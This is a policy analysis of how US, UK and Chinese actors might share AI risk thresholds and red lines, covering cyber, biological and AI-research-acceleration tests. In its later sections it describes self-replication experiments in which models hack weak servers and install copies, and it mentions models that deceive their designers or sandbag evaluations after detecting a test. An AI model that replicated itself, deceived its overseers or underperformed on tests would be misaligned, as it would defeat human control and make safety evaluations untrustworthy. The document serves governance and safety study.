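Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. In the first version, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line marks where risk becomes unacceptable. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. These red lines are thresholds on a scale of risk, whereas diplomats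 usually use the term for outright prohibitions. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This wording resembles Anthropic's uplift threshold but lacks the word "significantly", so a strict reader could apply it to a much weaker model.

The table applies the cyber texts to Heron's result.

| Framework | Basis of the cyber threshold | Does Heron cross it? |
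|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability | Probably. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, and that model also finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability | Not on this evidence, because the range has a planned route of attack and weak defences |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift and expected harm | Unclear until someone estimates the added harm |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in July 2026 | No |
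| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Risk, judged from setting, attacker and ability | Unclear from the score alone |

Two real models show the same inconsistency. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in April 2026, it introduced safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, later finished the range in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. The model still had safeguards, but a foreign government could not have learned from Anthropic's policy what score would require them.

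### One text, two verdicts

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a single company's threshold. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given any model that rating.

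OpenAI slowed development before it had confirmed the rating. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

OpenAI can release a model that it rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. A Chinese official who read "Critical" as equivalent to the Shanghai red line might therefore expect a halt where OpenAI requires only stronger safeguards. The meaning of "Critical" may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI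 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An agreement that referred to OpenAI's levels would have to name the version of the framework.

### Why training compute is a weak common unit

California and the EU avoid these disputes over wording by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An inspector could check that figure against a computing centre's records, which makes it a convenient way to decide which models to test.

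The number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of danger because developers keep getting more capability from each operation. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a period in which the computing used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective increase is ninefold, but the number of operations only triples.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The count includes reinforcement learning, and some of the models below that number advanced the frontier. A very capable model could therefore fall below the limit in California's law.

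In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a smaller, unmonitored cluster is enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could watch every large cluster and still miss it. A reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may exceed 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, so a compute limit could still catch some of the most capable systems.

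Lowering the limit to 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's figure, would catch more dangerous models but also many harmless ones, and further gains in efficiency would make that limit less effective too. Chinese experts have also moved away from defining frontier AI by compute. The World Internet Conference report defines it by its abilities and sets no fixed figure for training compute. The report recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance for risks with widespread and almost irreversible consequences.

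OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. It measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. Unlike compute, it reflects gains from more efficient algorithms. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that turns the raw model into one that can write code or solve scientific problems.

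Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows that loss and general ability can rank models differently. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of general ability (149 against 137). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the less capable model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss varies with the test data and with how a model divides text into tokens, which makes developers hard to compare. Kaplan would combine several measures, including ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors stationed inside the companies.

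### From ability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common unit for cyber and biological misuse. They estimate it separately for each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm they would expect criminals to cause without AI, and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. AI can increase any of the three factors, by drawing in more attackers, helping more of them succeed or making each success more damaging.

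One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to divide it into stages and multiply the probabilities of completing each stage once the attacker has reached it. Where the attacker has alternative methods, only one needs to work. Suppose phishing gets into a network 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 40% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%.

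The last step adjusts for release conditions. A model that anyone can use through a public interface has a scale factor of 1. The factor is lower if only vetted customers have access and higher if the weights are released, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools. Anterola and colleagues use 2 for open weights.

In an invented example, criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year. Of these attempts, 1% succeed without AI, and 1.5% succeed when Heron is available through a public interface. Each success causes $2 million of harm.

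| | Total expected harm per year | Added by Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 × 1% × $2 million = $200 million | – |
| Heron, public interface | 10,000 × 1.5% × $2 million = $300 million | $100 million |
| Heron, open weights | 2 × $300 million = $600 million | $400 million |

If governments had agreed that a model may add at most $250 million a year, the developer of Heron could offer it through a public interface but could not release its weights, even though the model and its test score would be the same in both cases.

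This result depends on what the scale factor multiplies. The table follows the general formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which scales all AI-assisted harm, but the paper's cyber calculations scale only the harm that AI adds. The open weights add 2 × $100 million, or $200 million, by that method, which is within the limit.

Scaling only the added harm makes more sense. If access restrictions reduced Heron's factor to 0.01, the general formula would give $3 million of AI-assisted harm, $197 million less than the harm without AI, as if restricting access to Heron prevented nearly all the existing crime. Scaling only the added harm gives a plausible $1 million. Governments would therefore have to agree on the formula as well as the limit, although a limit of $150 million would separate the two releases under either method.

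### The effect on open-weight developers

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. A limit on expected harm would affect the two industries differently, because open-weight developers would have to stop at a lower level of ability. With a $250 million limit, and if only the added harm is scaled, a model like Heron could raise the success rate from 1% to 2.25% through a public interface, but only to about 1.63% with open weights.

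A threshold based on ability alone would treat both models equally and ignore a real difference in danger, since a company can cut off an abusive customer but cannot recall downloaded weights. The Chinese government might still see a harm limit as a rule designed to hold back its companies, particularly if an American institute chose the factor of 2.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion of cyber harm a year if its weights were open, compared with $0.32 billion if only vetted customers had access. This ratio of more than 400 to 1 comes entirely from assumed scale factors. Before accepting it, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for evidence of how often attackers get past American companies' identity checks.

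Chinese developers could also reduce a model's capabilities before releasing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A harm limit would give developers a reason to do more of this, because a lower chance of success could offset a higher scale factor.

### Cyberattack, where the method is usable

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide data. Anterola and colleagues take an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They estimate that a model at Mythos Preview's level, available through a public interface, would add $67.9 billion to that total. To keep the increase below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface offers.

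However, the dollar figure does not depend much on hacking ability. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other high-volume crime that does not require a model to take over a network. A model that never finishes The Last Ones would still add that amount in the same calculation. A $1 billion limit would therefore apply to weak models as well as strong ones, which makes it a poor translation of OpenAI's High threshold.

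Anterola and colleagues avoid this difficulty by basing their proposed minimum threshold on the test itself. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model had completed all of The Last Ones, using a fixed scaffold, 100 million tokens per attempt and a preset number of attempts. Stricter thresholds above this one would cover the discovery of vulnerabilities in real software and unaided attacks on well-defended targets. Developers could set their own thresholds lower, but not higher.

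The rule applies when the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter, but with the interval used, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.3%. Whether a model triggers the rule therefore depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

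Still, an institute in any of the three countries could apply this rule if it had the range. Heron would trigger it, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have. Kimi K3, which finished the range once in ten attempts, would also trigger it if its testers used the specified token limit and scaffold. The best American models now finish the range in more than half their attempts, so the lowest threshold no longer distinguishes among them. An institute would need the stricter thresholds to tell these models apart, and those require tests that testers have less experience with.

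### Biology, where the evidence is too thin

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike than their cyber thresholds. OpenAI's High level covers meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats, and Google DeepMind's threshold covers uplift to people with low to medium resources. Both are close to Anthropic's threshold, which refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. But Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model has crossed this threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

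Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues have almost no data from which to estimate the three factors: how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each success causes. Experts can estimate the probabilities, but nobody can check the estimates against a record of past attacks.

Current tests also measure the wrong parts of the problem. GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an average of about 22% for experts. But an attacker also has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so a model can increase it more by helping at a stage where success is unlikely. In a hypothetical case, raising the chance of successful planning from 80% to 100% increases the overall chance by a quarter, while raising the chance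 of success at a laboratory stage from 1% to 3% triples it. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and biological design software are already weakening some of these practical barriers.

Trials that cover most of the process give uncertain results. In Anthropic's expert trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have performed below its ability because it detected the test.

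Anterola and colleagues do not propose a biological threshold that a government could use today. They describe the evidence such a threshold would need, above all expert panels' estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages. The United States, Britain and China could agree on the wording of a biological threshold quite easily, but they would not yet have a reliable way to tell whether a model had crossed it.

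### Measuring the acceleration of AI research

Companies also watch for models that automate AI research, because faster progress would leave less time to understand and protect against each new model. Harm from this ability would not come through any single kind of attack, so Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of progress instead.

OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is twice the expected rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The two numerical thresholds give the same amount of extra progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three and Anthropic's rate lasts a year. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months' worth of progress, and twice the normal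 rate for a year gives 24 months' worth. Both are 12 months more than usual.

Anterola and colleagues combine the texts in one test: progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and calculate

rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between releases

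They then divide this rate by the company's normal rate in a fixed earlier period. Anthropic's normal rate was about 16.4 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the normal rate, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

The rate was, however, above the doubling in Anthropic's own text. Because the period was short, Anthropic made only about seven months' worth of extra progress. At the same rate, it would have reached 12 months' worth after about seven months in total, without crossing the proposed threshold. Two texts that imply equal progress can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same company.

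The blog post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold threshold comes too late. It calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold took effect. It adds that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for every tracked danger except self-improvement. The post proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as judged by an independent body.

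Public scores and release dates would let outsiders do the calculation, although a company could slow its measured rate by delaying a release. Outsiders would also need to know why progress had accelerated, since a developer might have bought more computers, or a company that was behind might have copied its rivals' methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of this evidence, including how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Chinese and American evaluators would need comparable figures from each other's developers to tell whether progress had accelerated because of automation or because a company was catching up.

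### Objections to a limit on expected harm

Many of the inputs are guesses. The $500 billion estimate of cybercrime has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the scale factors themselves and adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to the total. They also reached two estimates of how often a model like Mythos Preview would succeed in taking over a company's network. Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives 8.4%, while the cyber range gives 60%. They used 60% in their totals and say they cannot yet explain the difference.

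The result can also look more precise than it is. In the Heron example, if the number of attempts, the rise in the success rate and the harm per success could each be half or double the value given, the harm added through a public interface could be anywhere from $12.5 million to $800 million. The same evidence is therefore consistent with harm below or above the $250 million limit. Anterola and colleagues recommend carrying such ranges through the whole calculation but have not yet done so for their cyber estimate.

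Their estimate leaves out the use of AI for defence, which would reduce the harm. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added high-volume crime, the $67.9 billion would fall to $30.7 billion. That is still far above $1 billion, so the omission casts more doubt on the exact figure than on their conclusion about public access. They are less confident about access for vetted customers, where the estimate is below $1 billion but depends heavily on the assumed scale factors.

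Even with better data, governments would still have to decide how much harm is tolerable. A limit in dollars gives more weight to victims in rich countries, where a similar attack usually costs more. Governments might also count only harm to their own citizens, or refuse to count intrusions by their own intelligence services. Anterola and colleagues compare their annual totals with $1 billion, which California's law applies to damage from a single incident. Neither Britain nor China has adopted that figure as a limit for AI.

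## Proposals for red lines that all three countries would share

Red lines are outright bans, so governments can agree on them without first deciding how much harm to tolerate. Scientists from the United States, Britain and China have signed several lists of red lines, and Chinese and American leaders have stated two of their own, both about military decisions. The three governments have not agreed on a test for any of them, and doing so would be hard. Two Chinese teams tested the same model for self-replication and got nearly the same score, but disagreed about whether it had crossed a red line.

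### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings that four computer scientists started in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five lines:

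- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
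- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The fifth line protects the rest, because tests are unreliable when a model hides its abilities. The signatories put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their models will not cross the lines. They also wanted countries to register large models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

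IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists signatories including Russell from the United States, Robert Trager of Oxford from Britain, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. They signed as individuals, and none listed UK AISI or its American counterpart as an affiliation. The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is some evidence of interest among Chinese officials, but the account comes from the scientists and does not commit the officials to anything.

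Six months later, in Venice, the group issued a second proposal. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be near or over a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would need a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. The statement also called for countries to work towards recognizing each other's safety frameworks. Its signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and, again, Trager.

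The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. The participants concluded that some existing systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Russell and Bowman signed from the United States, and Trager and Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signed from Britain. The Chinese signatories included Wei Kai of the state-run CAICT, so the statement had closer ties to the Chinese government than to the American or British governments.

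### The Global Call and the proposals of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which took the idea beyond AI scientists, began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called on governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The organizers wanted these limits to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

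More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; two members of Britain's House of Lords; Beijing-AISI; and Z.ai as a company. Support is broad partly because signatories had to accept little. The call gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

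The organizers of six workshops reported that the same six areas of risk came up every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They call this independent convergence, but they convened the workshops themselves. They list the British government among the participants, but not the US or Chinese governments. One of the workshops led to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which also covers AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights.

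Several 2026 proposals are narrower. The IDAIS scientists met in London in April and warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they asked governments to recognize cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and work together to prevent them.

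The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, found four dangers that recur in national policies: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the group's report, describes the group's plan for closer scrutiny of models that were trained with roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and show abilities well beyond earlier models. A compute threshold that high would exclude most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

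In September, 22 leaders signed the statement in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the signatories did not specify the thresholds and did not include the American, Chinese or British leaders.

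Three days later, a coalition that included the Global Call's organizers published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The coalition wants governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. It proposes using the companies' own thresholds as the starting point for a common threshold that independent experts would verify. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had also called for international red lines that month, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

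In late September, the coalition was still urging governments to open negotiations. By early December, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, the United States, Britain and China had no joint agreement on red lines.

### What each proposal would forbid

| Proposal | Dangers named | What it would forbid or limit |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Self-replication and self-improvement, power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception | Mostly abilities; power seeking is a behaviour |
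| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | The Beijing list | No new ban; warning levels of ability for the existing lines |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and escape from human control | Behaviours |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, first set of examples | Nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, harm to children, mass persuasion | Uses |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, second set of examples | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, systems that nobody can shut down | Called behaviours, but mostly worded as abilities |
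| Tsinghua University on IDAIS, London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Calls for coordinated prevention |
| GCSP on the Strategic Foresight Group, July 2026 | Cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, loss of control | No ban; closer scrutiny above a level of compute and ability |
| President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026 | Loss of human control, evasion of test safeguards, unauthorized access to real systems | No ban; capability thresholds still to be set |
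| AI Safety Connect, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Self-improvement above a common threshold, until it is safe |

Most of the lists include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. UK AISI already tests for all three, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for closely related abilities, so these are the most likely subjects for a shared test.

The kind of red line, shown in the last column, determines what evidence a government would need. Testers can look for a forbidden ability before release. They can also try to elicit a forbidden behaviour, but a model that recognizes the test may behave well only during the test. A forbidden use depends on what people do with the model, so no test of the model can show whether anyone has broken the rule.

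### The lines that American and Chinese leaders have stated

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not mention such an agreement, according to the US broadcaster VOA.

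The only public wording is therefore Bessent's, and it varied within one interview. Mint quoted him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a third version, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. A ship's gun that automatically fires at an incoming drone would break the first rule but probably not the other two.

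"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Neither line depends on a capability test. A country could comply with the nuclear line while using the most capable model in the world, or break it by connecting a crude program to a missile launcher. To check compliance, an inspector would need to see how each country's forces make decisions, and a score on a capability test such as The Last Ones would not help. The two understandings, neither of which includes Britain, show that Washington and Beijing can agree on a prohibition, but not that they could agree on a limit to how capable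 a model may be.

Experts in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua have tried to define these red lines more precisely. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

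Capability tests would be somewhat relevant to the cyber proposals, because an autonomous system might exceed its instructions. A system that could not break into a well-defended network would be unlikely to attack a nuclear command system by accident. Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals.

### How a red line becomes testable

A government can turn a red line into a test in four steps. The example uses the earlier red line "No AI system may attack a hospital's computers" and Heron, the fictional model from previous sections.

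1. Name the prohibited outcome. Here, a model breaks into a hospital's network.
2. Choose a warning ability that a model would need to cause that outcome, and set the level low enough to leave time to act. For example, the model can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help.
3. Define a measurable task. Testers give the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, with a fixed scaffold and 100 million tokens per attempt.
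4. Agree on the response. If the model succeeds even once, the developer does not release its weights, and independent experts must approve its safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it.

Heron succeeded twice, so it would trigger the response, but it would not have crossed the red line because it has not attacked a hospital. The warning ability can miss some dangers, because a person with hacking skills might attack a hospital with help from a model too weak to finish the range. The governments would need a separate uplift test for that case.

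The fourth step has received the least attention. The Global Call cites OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level of cyber ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI briefly paused some training and later released a Critical model to vetted customers. The companies' frameworks therefore provide warning levels that governments could use, but governments that wanted a ban would have to specify for themselves what happens when a model reaches one.

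### Self-replication, a line with conflicting verdicts

Self-replication is a useful case because researchers in China and the West have tested it repeatedly since the Beijing statement. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models to software tools and told each to copy itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in 90%. The models did not have to break into another computer or obtain money to run the copy.

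In April 2025, UK AISI published RepliBench, a broader set of tests for self-replication. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, starting copies and keeping them running. With ten tries at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only nine when the tasks were in their hardest versions. The models did well on many components but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. UK AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

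These findings are compatible. The Fudan team showed that a model could do one central part of the task under easy conditions, and UK AISI found that models still failed at other parts an uncontrolled system would need. A model can score well on each part and still be unlikely to complete the whole task, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

The two teams also judged their results by different standards. Fudan's standard matches the Beijing wording, under which no system should even be *able* to copy itself without human approval and help. The Fudan researchers had asked for the copies, so the models arguably had approval, but no help. UK AISI's standard was whether the models posed a credible threat in the real world.

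A disagreement within China shows the effect of the standard more clearly. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version never replicated itself, the 32-billion version succeeded 40% of the time, and the 72-billion version always succeeded, slightly more often than Fudan found for a model of the same family and size. Yet the laboratory put self-replication in its yellow zone, because it reserves the red line for unauthorized copying that causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure. It also wants infrastructure engineers and security experts to make the final judgment, since an automated score cannot show how much disruption would follow.

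Later tests included the break-in that Fudan's tests had left out. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American safety group, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models could hack a vulnerable server, install a working copy of a model there and have the copy repeat the process. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

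However, Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* explains that the researchers told the Claude and GPT models to install Alibaba's Qwen rather than copy themselves, because the public cannot download the Claude and GPT files. The Beijing line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so Opus 4.6 would not break it by installing a weaker model. The Qwen models did copy themselves, so their scores measure self-replication in the strict sense. Qwen3.6-27B scored 33%, and a larger model from the previous generation scored 19%. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B also spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped the experiment.

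The targets were deliberately weak. Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared them to "soft jelly" and pointed out that a company would probably notice 100 gigabytes of model files crossing its network. The second objection will weaken if smaller models become capable enough. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and less if compressed.

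Anthropic reported newer results on self-replication in October 2026. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish. Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be only months away from spreading across everyday devices on their own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026).

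On a literal reading of the Beijing statement, then, developers have already crossed the self-replication line. One of them is Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and whose chief executive signed the statement. American developers with stronger models have crossed it too. Under Shanghai AI Laboratory's definition, none of these tests shows that a model has crossed the line, because none caused disruption outside an experiment.

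The three governments could set a workable red line by prohibiting the outcome in the laboratory's definition and treating the ability to replicate fully onto another computer as the warning sign. The test would need a fixed set of machines with realistic security, and open-weight models would have to install their own files. Testers of closed models could substitute the files of another model of similar size and ability. For open-weight models, any response to the warning would have to come before release.

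### Objections and replies

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave much of the Beijing list open to interpretation. Futurism similarly complained that the Venice statement was clear about what governments should do but vague about the risks. The Global Call's organizers reply that experts and diplomats should settle the definitions later. That is a reasonable way to start a campaign, but the two verdicts on Qwen2.5 show that the result depends on the definitions. A treaty that left them undefined would postpone the dispute until a particular company's model was being judged.

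Critics also argue that AI has already crossed some of the lines. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) suggested this within days of the Beijing meeting. The claim was premature in 2024, but it is now fair for self-replication and perhaps for cyberattacks. The Beijing signatories had wanted reliable tests in place before there was any meaningful risk of a model crossing the lines.

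Governments can still ban something that already exists. The Global Call's organizers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which countries destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But those countries knew where their stockpiles were, whereas nobody knows who holds copies of a downloaded model. A late agreement could therefore restrict future releases and harmful uses of open-weight models, but it could not undo past releases.

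If a red line is precise, developers also know how far they can go. Suppose the three governments ban the release of any model that finishes a cyber range in at least half of its attempts, and testers run ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 55% would have about a 26% chance of finishing four times or fewer and being cleared for release. If its developer could submit three versions of equal ability, the chance that at least one would be cleared is about 60%.

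The early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice would address this problem well. If two successes in ten triggered an independent review, the same model would avoid review only about 0.5% of the time, or just over 1% if the developer submitted three versions. A developer could still aim just below the warning level, but its model would then be much further from the red line. Testers could also keep some tasks private and count all the versions a developer submits.

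The hardest objection to answer is that nobody would enforce the red lines. The Global Call's organizers propose a treaty, national laws with licences and audits, and an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They think the International Network could play a role in that body, but China is not a member of the Network. The Beijing signatories would use market access as the incentive to comply. China already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and would probably object if foreign auditors could exclude its models from markets.

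The US position is no more encouraging. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that both he and Xi wanted regulation, but at the summit there he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Global Call's organizers point out that smaller countries agreed to ban landmines without the largest military powers. Such a ban can protect people in the countries that sign it because they stop laying mines, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the developers of most of the leading models.

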